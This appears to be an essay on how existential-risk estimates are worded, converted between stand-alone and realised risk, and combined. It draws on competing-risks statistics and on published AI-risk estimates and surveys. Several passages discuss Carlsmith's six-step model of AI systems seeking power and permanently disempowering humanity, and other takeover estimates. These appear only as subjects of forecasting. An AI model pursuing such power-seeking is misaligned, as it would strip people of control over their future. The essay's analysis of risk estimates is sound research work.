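Insurers should base their prices on realised risk. A company that sells cover against fatal accidents does not have to pay for a crash at 70 if the customer has already died of cancer at 60. People make personal plans on the same basis. Someone deciding whether to save for a pension that starts in 2060 needs the total risk up to that date, because it makes no difference to the pension which catastrophe came first. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a pandemic needs the chance that one will actually happen. For similar reasons, *Conditional crude probabilities of death for English cancer patients* recommends considering realised figures when the audience is patients and clinicians.

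Forecasting contests usually ask about realised risk too, because their organisers want to compare predictions with events. In a recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any source would kill more than a tenth of the world's population, and the chance that AI would directly cause one on that scale. Both questions are about what will actually happen. A contest could instead cancel a question about pandemics if something else destroyed humanity first. The forecasts would then give the risk only in futures where nothing else did so first, and that can differ a good deal from stand-alone risk.

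Researchers and funders who want to know which danger is greater should start with stand-alone risks, but these do not show how much more benefit would come from working on one danger than on another. In the pandemic example, eliminating the risk from AI would lower total risk from 55% to 10%, while eliminating the risk from pandemics would lower it only to 50%. The first reduction is nine times the second, although the stand-alone risks differ only fivefold. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends comparing risks by their contribution to the total, but "contribution" could mean either the reduction from eliminating a risk or the realised risk. The two measures are close when AI's danger comes first. If AI's danger comes in the last twenty years, the realised risk from pandemics rises to 9.5%, but eliminating the risk from pandemics still lowers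 the total by only five percentage points.

The right figure for totalling all risks depends on who made the estimates. One person, or a team working from a single set of assumptions, can report realised risks, which add up to the total and show how often each danger would be the cause. Someone collecting estimates from separate specialists should ask for stand-alone risks and then combine them, because each specialist's realised figure would depend on a different guess about the other risks.

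## How to word an estimate and tell what a published one assumes

Before using a published estimate for any of these purposes, a reader has to work out what it measures. Six details matter, and estimators rarely give them all in one place:

- *Outcome*: whether the estimate covers only extinction, any existential catastrophe, or also disasters that most people would survive.
- *Cause*: which catastrophes count, and whether a pandemic that someone designs with AI's help belongs under AI or under pandemics.
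- *Horizon*: the date by which the catastrophe has to happen.
- *Other catastrophes*: whether the estimator supposed that nothing else could destroy humanity, or allowed for the chance that something else would do so first.
- *Human effort*: whether the estimator supposed that people would work on the risk as hard as they do now, or as hard as the estimator expects them to.
- *Technology*: whether the estimate holds only if some technology, such as human-level AI, arrives.

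Assuming that a technology arrives has much the same effect as Samotsvety's condition about APS-AI. It excludes catastrophes that would have prevented the technology from arriving, even if the estimator never thought about them, but it doesn't exclude later catastrophes.

Michael Aird compiled a public database of existential risk estimates that keeps unconditional and conditional estimates apart. For example, a forecaster might think that human-level AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by then. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, the forecaster's unconditional estimate is 12%. In a single list, the 12% and 20% would look like conflicting estimates of the same probability.

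Separating conditional from unconditional estimates helps only if the person compiling them notices which are conditional. Lifland put his assumption about other catastrophes in a footnote, where anyone copying his 35% into a spreadsheet could easily miss it.

### Whether effort stays at today's level

The *business-as-usual assumption* means estimating a risk as if efforts to reduce it stayed at today's level. It is easy to confuse with the no-other-catastrophe assumption, because both replace the future the estimator expects with a simpler one. But an estimator can make either without the other.

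Beard, Rowe and Fox generally read the estimates in their review as assuming business as usual, meaning that people would go on reducing each risk "roughly as much as they did" at the time of the assessment. They suspected that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better government, but they added that economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

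The rule is convenient for a reviewer, but it does not match what every estimator meant. Ord says his estimates already allow for humanity responding to the risks, so his one in thirty for engineered pandemics includes the effect of whatever vaccines, treaties and laboratory rules he expects. A reader who took it for a business-as-usual estimate and lowered it to allow for better vaccines would count the vaccines' benefit twice.

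Together, the two assumptions give four answers to the question "What is the risk from pandemics?" Suppose a biologist thinks the stand-alone risk from pandemics is 10% if effort stays at today's level and 6% if it grows as expected. Suppose also that AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity before any of the danger from pandemics arises, and that the risks are independent.

| Risk from pandemics | Effort stays at today's level | Effort grows as expected |
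|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 10% | 6% |
| Realised | 5% | 3% |

Two biologists who agree about every fact could still publish different estimates, one 10% and the other 3%. If a reader knew only that the first biologist had assumed business as usual, they could explain the drop from 10% to 6%, but not the drop from 6% to 3%.

Each column has its uses. Someone deciding whether to start a new programme wants to know what will happen without it, so an estimate that assumes today's level of effort is a natural starting point. A forecaster wants one that assumes the expected level. But a listener who hears only an estimate that already includes everyone's expected efforts may conclude that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, and giving both numbers avoids this.

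The estimator should also state which year's level of effort the estimate assumes. "Today's level" in a 2021 estimate means the 2021 level, and a reader in 2026 who misses the date will assume the wrong amount of work on the risk.

### An estimate built from six steps

Even a long and careful report can leave one of the six details unclear. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and their product is 5.1%, or about 5%. Lifland used the same six steps with a deadline of 2100. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the steps.

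Most of the details of Carlsmith's estimate are easy to find. The outcome is an existential catastrophe in roughly Ord's sense, and the horizon is 2070. Carlsmith defines the cause narrowly, leaving out AI that gives too much power to the wrong people and AI failures that do not involve seeking power.

Carlsmith also accounts for smaller catastrophes and how people would respond to them. He gives only 65% to the fourth step, harmful power-seeking by deployed systems, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and prompt people to respond. He gives only 40% to the fifth, permanent disempowerment, partly because the world might respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage.

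The 5.1% estimate starts with a 65% chance that it becomes "possible and financially feasible" to build APS systems, which Samotsvety called APS-AI. Dividing 5.1% by 65% gives 7.9%, the risk by 2070 if that happens. This is the better figure to compare with Samotsvety's 38%, which assumes that people develop AGI by 2070. The comparison is still inexact because Samotsvety included catastrophes without a takeover, and AGI is not quite the same thing as an APS system.

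It is harder to tell what Carlsmith assumed about other catastrophes. Early in the report he writes that people will probably be able to build agents that rival or exceed human abilities at some point, "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". But that remark is about what will eventually be possible, and he does not repeat the condition beside the 65%, which he describes as his own forecast of AI progress, informed partly by expert opinion.

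Some of that opinion may rest on the assumption that science will continue without major disruption. Carlsmith cites an early round of the AI researcher survey that later produced the 2047 date. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so the earlier respondents probably had to make this assumption, as the later ones did. Anyone who uses their dates without adjusting them makes the same assumption.

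The later steps look more like parts of a stand-alone estimate. Carlsmith's main reasons why each might fail concern AI systems and how people respond to them, not a war or pandemic happening first. On balance, the 5% is probably close to a stand-alone risk, although he may not have considered the question.

Whether Carlsmith's 65% assumes that no other catastrophe comes first hardly matters for this estimate. If the 65% allowed for a 3% chance that something else destroys humanity before APS systems become feasible, removing that chance would raise the 65% to 67% and the product from 5.1% to 5.3%. That change is small next to the range of about 1% to about 40% that Carlsmith got by trying low and high values for the steps. With a 30% chance of an earlier catastrophe, the same correction would raise the product to 7.3%, and leaving the assumption unstated would start to matter.

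### What the researcher survey asked

AI Impacts, the research group behind that survey, asked about extinction separately from timelines. In 2023 it gave each respondent one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results:

| Cause and horizon in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
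|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

None of the three questions includes the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and none mentions other catastrophes or human effort. Read literally, they ask for the realised risk, because they ask what AI will actually cause. A researcher who expected a nuclear war to destroy humanity first should therefore have given a lower answer, but it seems unlikely that many respondents made that adjustment.

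Some respondents may even have done the opposite. About seven in ten of those who gave a date for full automation answered the version with the instruction about science, and the rest answered the version about occupations, which didn't include it. The extinction question came at the end of the survey, so those who had seen the instruction might still have had it in mind.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so anyone with the data could compare the two groups of respondents' answers about extinction. A difference would be hard to interpret, since the timeline questions also differ in other ways. If there were no difference, the instruction probably had little effect on the later answers.

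The cause named in the question had a more visible effect. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control should be no more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the estimates from researchers who answered the narrower question had a higher median and mean. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the researchers were randomly assigned and the samples were large. Perhaps the narrower question brought a particular scenario to mind.

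AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, well below the 16.2% in the first row of the table. Supposing that such machines will exist should raise the risk from AI or leave it unchanged. The format may explain the lower mean, since people who have to give good outcomes a share of the 100% may leave less for bad ones.

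AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the 2023 answers were still being used as a benchmark in November 2026. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the first of the three questions, word for word. The models' median answer was 10%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The models' answers also varied much less, with the middle 90% ranging from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

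Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements, since they probably echo published surveys. The two questions shared wording, but Kauk's prompt also asked each model to choose the main cause from a list of four, which the researchers' question did not include. One of the causes, malicious use, had AI-enabled bioterrorism as an example, so the models' prompt indicated that AI-assisted pandemics count as AI risk.

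### Why a clause need not explain the gap between 5% and 50%

A far higher number came from a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where the physicist Greg Kestin interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, before an audience of about 180. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

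They took the first of AI Impacts' three questions and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer was 50% before the event, ten times the researchers' median, and 70% afterwards.

The added clause is an assumption about effort. It excludes futures in which governments stop or seriously restrict AI companies, although the companies may still work on safety themselves. It may be stricter than business as usual, since some existing rules could count as impediments. It leaves open whether another catastrophe might come first, since a pandemic that killed everyone would hardly be an "external intervention".

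Excluding government action should raise the answers of people who think it would help, but it is implausible that the clause alone explains the whole gap. Someone who would answer 50% with the clause and 5% without it would have to think intervention was at least 90% likely, even if they expected it to remove the danger entirely. Someone who thought intervention was 80% likely would answer at least 10% without the clause, because there would still be a 20% chance that companies went unimpeded, with a 50% risk in that case.

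Kestin and Soares mention several other possible causes:

- *Who answered.* The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing extinction. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 published researchers, did not mention risk in the invitation, and paid people to take part.
- *How they answered.* The researchers could write any number. The audience chose among seven ranges, and the 50% is the midpoint of the range from 40% to 60%, which had the label "roughly a coin flip".
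- *When they answered.* AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

The choice of average also matters. The audience's mean was 50.5% and the researchers' was 16.2%, a ratio of about three rather than ten.

The clause cannot explain the rise during the event, because the question was the same both times. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. That is fairly good evidence that something other than wording, whether Soares's arguments or social pressure, can change such answers within about an hour. An organiser could measure the clause's effect by including it for only a random half of one audience.

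### What makes published claims hard to compare

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They found that the claims differ in severity and that the method of estimation tends to depend on the hazard. Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids or volcanoes partly from the record of past events. Every source on AI relied at least in part on opinion, as did 45% of the sources overall. An AI estimate is therefore more a matter of judgement than an asteroid estimate, which is closer to a measurement.

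Estimates made with the same method can still disagree. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from research that makes influenza more dangerous, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

A disagreement about conventions seems small by comparison. In the example of the two biologists, the effort assumption and the no-other-catastrophe assumption together changed the risk by a factor of about three. Ord allows for that much ordinary uncertainty in his own estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird thought even this was surprisingly precise for such a subject.

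Estimators should state the convention even when the risk is uncertain. They can remove the ambiguity with one sentence, even though nobody can remove most of the uncertainty about pandemics. Averaging more estimates won't correct the bias that arises when AI specialists report stand-alone risks and other specialists don't.

Beard, Rowe and Fox do not think that any single method is best, and they rate every method poorly on at least one of their four criteria. They ask estimators to set out their reasoning and uncertainty, and they praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for reporting how likely something is separately from how confident its experts are. The conventions behind an estimate belong in the same place. This is how much of that information some of the best-known AI estimates provide:

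| Estimate | Stated | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years; allows for humanity's response | Which AI failures count; whether another catastrophe could come first |
| Carlsmith, about 5%, later above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070; includes the chance that the technology does not become feasible | Whether the 65% for feasibility allows for an earlier catastrophe |
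| Lifland, 35% | Takeover by misaligned AI this century; "no other catastrophes" | Whether "catastrophes" includes those that humanity would survive |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, median 5% (first question) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | Horizon, other catastrophes and effort |
| Kestin and Soares, median 50% before the event | The same outcome and cause; AI companies largely unimpeded | Horizon, other catastrophes and what counts as intervention |
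| Kauk, median 10% | The same question, with a list of causes that includes AI-enabled bioterrorism | Horizon, other catastrophes and effort |

Only Lifland mentions other catastrophes alongside the estimate. The missing time horizons are easier to overlook. "Within 100 years" means by about 2120 for Ord and by 2123 for the researchers who answered AI Impacts' third question, so neither estimate is exactly comparable to one for 2100. AI Impacts points out that a 5% risk within a century implies at least a 5% risk over all time, but a 5% risk over all time does not imply a 5% risk within a century.

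### Model questions

Someone collecting new estimates can settle most of these matters in advance. The questions below are about pandemics, but other risks need only small changes. They should all begin with the same definitions:

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It should be dated from the moment it becomes unavoidable. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic should count under AI.

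For the stand-alone risk:

> Imagine that only a pandemic can cause an existential catastrophe before the end of 2100. Otherwise the world develops as you expect, including new technology, disasters that humanity survives, and efforts to reduce pandemic risk. What is the probability that a pandemic causes an existential catastrophe before the end of 2100?

For the realised risk:

> Taking into account everything that could cause an existential catastrophe, what is the probability that the first one happens before the end of 2100 and that a pandemic causes it?

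For the total risk:

> What is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens before the end of 2100, whatever its cause?

The stand-alone question needs the word "can." If it said "Imagine that nothing else *causes* an existential catastrophe," respondents might discard the futures in which something else does, which is how a risk of 90% became 98% in the example of two equal dangers. Because AI-designed pathogens count as an AI risk here, "a pandemic" means one whose pathogen nobody used AI to design.

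To get a business-as-usual estimate, the organiser can replace the words about effort with "except that people's efforts to reduce the risk from pandemics stay at their 2026 level". If the organiser wants to compare the answers to the three questions, all three should include this change.

A respondent can check the three answers for consistency. The realised risk should be no higher than the stand-alone risk, because any pandemic that destroys humanity before another catastrophe does would also have destroyed it if no other catastrophe were possible. The stand-alone risk should be no higher than the total risk, because in every future where a pandemic would have destroyed humanity, either the pandemic or an earlier catastrophe does. Answers of 5.5%, 10% and 55% are consistent, but a stand-alone risk of 10% is inconsistent with a total risk of 8%.

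If the risk depends on a technology, the organiser can ask for the chance that the technology arrives by the horizon and for the risk if it does. The organiser should then multiply each respondent's two answers before taking the median. Suppose three people give arrival chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, and risks after arrival of 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Their products are 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median estimate is 9%. Multiplying the two medians, which are both 50%, would give 25% instead.

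The answer format needs the same care. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* mentions a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Participants gave much lower estimates after seeing example odds for other unlikely events. An organiser who wants to compare several risks should use one format and show everyone the same examples, or none.

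A single line is enough to report the result:

> Cause: probability and range; kind of risk; outcome; horizon; effort; any technology condition; who estimated it and when.

The biologist's stand-alone estimate might then read:

> In December 2026, one biologist estimated the stand-alone risk of an existential catastrophe from pandemics by the end of 2100, meaning the risk if no other catastrophe occurs, at 6% (range 2–15%). The estimate excludes AI-designed pathogens, assumes the expected level of effort to reduce the risk, and is not conditional on any technology being developed.

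The same line works for older estimates, with "not stated" wherever the estimator left something out. A reader should not fill such a gap with a guess, because the next person to copy the line will take the guess for the estimator's own assumption. For the best-known number from the researcher survey, it would read:

In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The estimate has no date and isn't conditional on any technology being developed. It also leaves unspecified the kind of risk and how much effort goes into reducing it.

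## Converting between a risk taken alone and its chance of being the one that happens

Converting between stand-alone and realised risks requires estimates of the other risks, a rough idea of when each catastrophe might occur, and an assumption about how the risks are related. The arithmetic comes from the study of mortality, where mathematicians first needed it to answer a question about smallpox.

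### Bernoulli's question about smallpox

Eighteenth-century doctors could protect people from smallpox by inoculation, deliberately giving them a usually mild case. Inoculation killed about one patient in 300, according to an estimate of the time cited in *Multiple decrements or competing risks* (Seal 1977), a history of the subject. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wanted to know how much longer people would live if smallpox could not kill them. Colleagues read his answer to the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in the spring of 1760, and it appeared in print six years later, according to *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek 2002).

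As Birnbaum (1979) explains in *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks*, nobody could tell how long a person who died of smallpox would otherwise have lived. Bernoulli therefore assumed that each year smallpox infects one in eight of the people who have not yet had it, and that it kills one in eight of those it infects. He also assumed that without smallpox, other diseases would go on killing people of each age at the same rate. He then applied these assumptions to the astronomer Edmond Halley's table of deaths in Breslau, starting with 1,300 newborns.

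In the tables of the English edition, Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, smallpox kills about 98 of these children by the age of 24 and other causes kill about 630, which leaves 572 alive. Without smallpox, about 652 would be alive, only 80 more, because some of the 98 would have died of something else by then. Bernoulli also calculated that life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months.

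The realised risk of dying of smallpox by 24 is 98 out of 1,300, or 7.6%. The stand-alone risk is about 12%, because 572 children survive to 24, about 12% fewer than the 652 who would survive without smallpox. Bernoulli's assumptions give nearly the same figure directly. If smallpox were the only cause of death, about 95% of children would catch it by 24, and an eighth of those would die. The realised risk is much lower because so many children died of other causes before they could catch smallpox, 283 of them in their first year.

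Statisticians now call the 7.6% a *crude probability* and the 12% a *net probability*. The word "net" can mislead because it usually suggests a subtraction, but the net probability is never smaller than the crude one.

Bernoulli designed his method for an infection that people catch only once. The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who criticised the paper within months, devised an alternative that also works for other causes of death. In 1843 Antoine Cournot published the general rule behind the method below, and the English actuary William Makeham apparently rediscovered it in 1867. Makeham later applied it to Bernoulli's problem in *On an application of the Theory of the Composition of Decremental Forces*.

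Seal describes a furious dispute over net probabilities among German actuaries, who had to estimate how many railway workers would become disabled if none died first. One actuary dismissed Johannes Karup, the main advocate of such figures, as a "conceited humbug". Another objected that eliminating one cause would change the others, which is still the most serious difficulty with the conversion. The name "competing risks" came much later, from a 1950 textbook by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

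### From stand-alone to realised risk

If stand-alone risks are independent, the chances of surviving them multiply. Humanity has a 70% chance of surviving a stand-alone risk of 30% and a 90% chance of surviving one of 10%, so its chance of surviving both is 63%. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to divide the total risk among the sources.

A source's *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that it causes the catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over the whole period gives the *accumulated hazard*, *h*. This is the average number of times the source would cause the catastrophe if humanity recovered instantly each time, so it can be greater than one, unlike a probability. A stand-alone risk of 30% has an accumulated hazard of 0.357, and one of 90% has 2.3.

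If *q* is a source's stand-alone risk, the conversion has four steps, in which ln is the natural logarithm and exp its inverse:

1. Turn each stand-alone risk into an accumulated hazard: *h* = −ln(1 − *q*).
2. Add the accumulated hazards of all the sources to get *H*.
3. Calculate the total risk: 1 − exp(−*H*).
4. Multiply the total by each source's share of the hazard: realised risk = (*h* / *H*) × total risk.

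Suppose that AI has a stand-alone risk of 30% this century and that pandemics and nuclear war have 10% each.

| Source | Stand-alone risk | Accumulated hazard | Share of hazard | Realised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30% | 0.357 | 62.9% | 27.2% |
| Pandemics | 10% | 0.105 | 18.6% | 8.0% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 0.105 | 18.6% | 8.0% |
| All three | | 0.567 | 100% | 43.3% |

The realised risks add up to the total, apart from rounding. Dividing the 43.3% in proportion to the stand-alone risks would be simpler but would understate the largest risk, because accumulated hazard grows faster than probability. It would give AI 26.0% and the others 8.7% each.

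The fourth step assumes that the hazard rates keep a constant ratio to one another, so they can rise or fall only by the same proportion. If a catastrophe happens, there is then a 62.9% chance that AI caused it, whether it happens in 2040 or 2090, so AI accounts for 62.9% of the total risk of catastrophe. Statisticians often credit this assumption to Chin Long Chiang, who used it in 1961, but Seal found that actuaries had already published it in the 1940s.

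Medical researchers sometimes skip the conversion and report a net probability as if it were the share of patients who will die of the disease. Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002), in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, write that this mistake is widespread in the medical literature. The mistake never makes the estimate too low, and it makes little difference when other causes of death are rare. In the example above, someone who made the same mistake would overstate by about a quarter the chance that a pandemic actually destroys humanity.

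### When the danger changes over time

The ratio between the hazard rates of different existential risks probably changes over time. The risk from asteroids is much the same every century, whereas someone may expect most of the risk from AI to fall within twenty years. The general method is to divide the period into short intervals, multiply the chance that humanity is still intact at the start of each interval by the chance that an AI catastrophe occurs during it, and add up the results.

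In symbols, let *a*(*t*) be AI's hazard rate at time *t*, and let *b*(*t*) be the combined hazard rate of everything else. The chance that no catastrophe has happened by time *t* is

> *S*(*t*) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ [*a*(*u*) + *b*(*u*)] d*u* )

and the two kinds of AI risk up to a horizon *T* are

> Realised risk = ∫₀ᵀ *a*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*
>
> Stand-alone risk = 1 − exp( −∫₀ᵀ *a*(*t*) d*t* )

The other dangers affect the realised risk, through *S*(*t*), but not the stand-alone risk. Statisticians call the realised risk, as a function of the horizon, the *cumulative incidence*. Andersen and colleagues think this name is unfortunate because it sounds like the accumulated hazard. In the example, AI's accumulated hazard by the end of the century is 0.357 and its cumulative incidence is 0.272.

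An analyst can get a useful answer without solving these integrals by dividing the century into periods within which the ratio is roughly constant and using the four steps in each. Suppose that all of AI's danger is spread evenly over the first half of the century, while the danger from pandemics and nuclear war is steady throughout.

In the first half, AI contributes all of its accumulated hazard, 0.357, while pandemics and nuclear war contribute half of theirs, 0.053 each. The sum is 0.462, which gives a 37% chance of a catastrophe by mid-century. AI accounts for 28.6 percentage points of that, and the other two for 4.2 points each. Humanity reaches the second half in 63% of futures. Pandemics and nuclear war then have a combined 10% chance of destroying it, which adds 3.15 points to the risk from each. The realised risks are therefore 28.6% for AI and 7.4% for each of the others.

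The next table repeats the calculation for other timings. The stand-alone risks stay at 30%, 10% and 10% and the total stays at 43.3%.

| When AI's danger falls | Realised AI risk | Realised pandemic risk | Realised nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the very start of the century | 30.0% | 6.65% | 6.65% |
| First half | 28.6% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Evenly throughout | 27.2% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Second half | 25.7% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
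| At the very end | 24.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

If the danger from AI comes at the start of the century instead of the end, the realised pandemic risk falls by almost a third, from 9.5% to 6.65%.

If the risks are independent, an analyst who knows nothing about their timing can still put limits on a realised risk. The upper limit is the stand-alone risk, which applies if the source comes before all the others. The lower limit is the stand-alone risk multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else, which applies if the source comes last. In this example, the limits are 10% and 6.3% for pandemics, and 30% and 24.3% for AI. Not knowing the timing matters proportionally less for AI because the other risks that could come before it are smaller.

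### From realised back to stand-alone risk

Going the other way, an analyst needs the realised risk *r* and the total risk *R* for the same period. If the risks are independent and their hazard rates keep a constant ratio,

> Stand-alone risk = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(*r* / *R*)

In the example, *r* is 27.2% for AI and *R* is 43.3%, so AI's share of the total is 0.629. Raising 1 − *R*, or 0.567, to that power gives 0.70, and subtracting this from 1 recovers the stand-alone risk of 30%.

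A realised risk cannot be converted to a stand-alone risk without the forecaster's total risk. Suppose a biologist reports a realised pandemic risk of 8%. The stand-alone risk is also 8% if the biologist thinks pandemics are the only danger, 10% if the biologist's total is 43.3%, and 15% if that total is 80%. Someone who uses their own total instead of the biologist's will get the wrong answer, even if their own total is the better forecast.

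Bernoulli's tables show how much the constant-ratio assumption can matter. By age 24, the realised risk of death from smallpox is 7.6% and the total risk of death is 56%. From these, the formula gives a stand-alone smallpox risk of 10.5%, but the correct figure is about 12%. The estimate is too low because nearly half of the deaths from other causes come in the first year of life, when smallpox accounts for only 17 of the 300 deaths. Between ages seven and eight, it accounts for more than a third of deaths. Applying the formula separately to each year of age and multiplying the chances of survival gives 11.9%.

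This correction is harder to make for existential risks, because a published estimate usually gives one figure for the whole period up to its horizon. An organiser who wants to convert realised risks should therefore ask for them by decade, or at least separately for the periods before and after very capable AI arrives.

### What records of deaths cannot show

Every conversion so far has assumed that the risks are independent. No amount of data on when people died and what they died of can test this assumption.

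Suppose 1,000 patients have two diseases. The first kills 300 of them within a year. The second kills 70 of the 700 survivors the following year. The hospital buys a perfect cure for the first disease and wants to know how many future patients like these will die of the second. The answer depends on how many of the 300 would have died of the second disease if they had been cured of the first, which is not in the records.

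| What would have happened to the 300 | Deaths from the second disease | Stand-alone risk |
|---|---|---|
| None would have died of the second disease | 70 | 7% |
| A tenth would have, as among the survivors | 100 | 10% |
| All of them would have | 370 | 37% |

The middle row assumes independence. The last row could be true if both diseases kill the same frail patients, and the first could be true if whatever makes people vulnerable to one disease protects them against the other. All three rows are compatible with the same hospital records.

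Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved the general result that for any set of crude probabilities, however the causes of death are related, some set of independent risks would produce exactly the same figures. Even a perfect fit between the data and a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the assumption is true.

The resulting error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's invented examples, animals that would survive the first disease longer tend to die sooner of the second. The first disease alone would kill 63% of the animals by age 10 (in arbitrary units), but an otherwise flawless calculation that assumes the diseases are independent gives 86%.

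Without any assumption about how the causes are related, the data only set limits on a cause's net probability. It can be no lower than the cause's crude probability and no higher than the probability of death from all causes together. Birnbaum credits these limits to the statistician Arthur Peterson. Respondents can use the same inequalities to check their answers to the three model questions. For the second disease, the limits are 7% and 37%, the first and last rows of the table.

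Despite this result, the formula for realised risk works whether or not the diseases are independent. It uses hazard rates that doctors can observe, which measure how often each disease kills patients who are still alive, with all the other diseases present. Independence is needed when someone assumes that the same hazard rates would hold without the other diseases. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* makes a similar distinction: statisticians can treat a competing death as if the patient had left the study when they estimate a hazard rate, but they cannot conclude from this what would happen if nobody died that way.

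Medical researchers have ways to narrow the range. They may know enough about the biology to specify how two diseases are related, and then need the data only to estimate the strength of that relationship and the other numbers in the model. Information about individual patients can also help, and *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which this information overturns Tsiatis's result. But those conditions are assumptions too. Barrett and Coolen's model has a setting for how closely two risks are related, and they point out that even the value that best fits the data can't establish whether the risks are independent.

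### When there are no cases at all

People who estimate existential risk are worse off than the hospital, because they have no records of such catastrophes and so cannot calculate even the realised risks. Tsiatis's result shows that records by themselves would not reveal the risk of each catastrophe taken alone. If astronomers found a thousand planets like Earth and learned when and how each civilisation had ended, they still could not tell how many of the civilisations that AI destroyed would otherwise have died in a pandemic.

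Researchers therefore have to infer how two existential risks are related by reasoning about how they work. For instance, a careless government might neglect both AI safety and laboratory safety, or AI systems capable of taking over might also be capable of stopping a pandemic. Smaller disasters can provide some evidence, since historians can study whether wars have made governments more reckless with dangerous technology. But researchers still have to argue that the pattern would hold for catastrophes that have never happened.

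One number is enough to express the conclusion of such an argument. Let *c* be the chance that a given danger would have destroyed humanity by the horizon in those futures where something else does so first. Then, with *r* and *R* as before,

> Stand-alone risk = *r* + *c* × (*R* − *r*)

This holds for any timing and any relation between the risks. The stand-alone risk equals the realised risk if *c* is zero and the total risk if *c* is one.

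In the earlier example of a great-power war, with B's danger first, B destroys humanity in 120 futures out of 1,000 and A does so in 74. Assuming independence sets *c* at 8.4%, which makes A's stand-alone risk 8.4% too. But most of B's 120 futures are war futures, and A would have struck in 26 of the 120, so *c* is about 22% and A's stand-alone risk is 10%.

The choice of *c* matters most for a small risk beside a large one. Suppose Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war is a realised risk and part of his total of about one in six. Assuming independence and a constant ratio, the stand-alone risk is 0.11%. If instead nuclear war would have destroyed humanity in one in a hundred of the futures that something else destroyed, the stand-alone risk is 0.27%. At one in twenty, it is 0.9%.

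An analyst might defend the higher values by arguing that an AI takeover is most likely in a world of hostile nuclear powers. Someone who thinks a takeover is just as likely in peacetime would choose a lower value. They would be disagreeing about international politics, and anyone who converts the 0.1% has to take a position on that question, even if they assume independence.

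## Adding separate risks up to a total

An analyst who has put several estimates on the same footing can combine them into a total risk. There are four ways to do this:

- *Add the realised risks.* Each ruined future has one cause, so realised risks do not overlap. They must come from one person or one set of assumptions, cover the same outcome and horizon, and follow one rule about where a catastrophe with two causes belongs.
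- *Multiply the chances of survival.* Subtract each stand-alone risk from 100%, multiply the results, and subtract the product from 100%. This is valid only if the risks are independent, so a shared cause such as a great-power war makes the answer wrong.
- *Ask for the total directly.* One question covers every cause, including those that nobody has thought to list, and the respondent need not work out how the risks are related. The drawback is that the answer gives no breakdown.
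- *Divide all futures into exclusive scenarios.* The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities sum to 100%. The total risk is the sum for the scenarios that end in an existential catastrophe.

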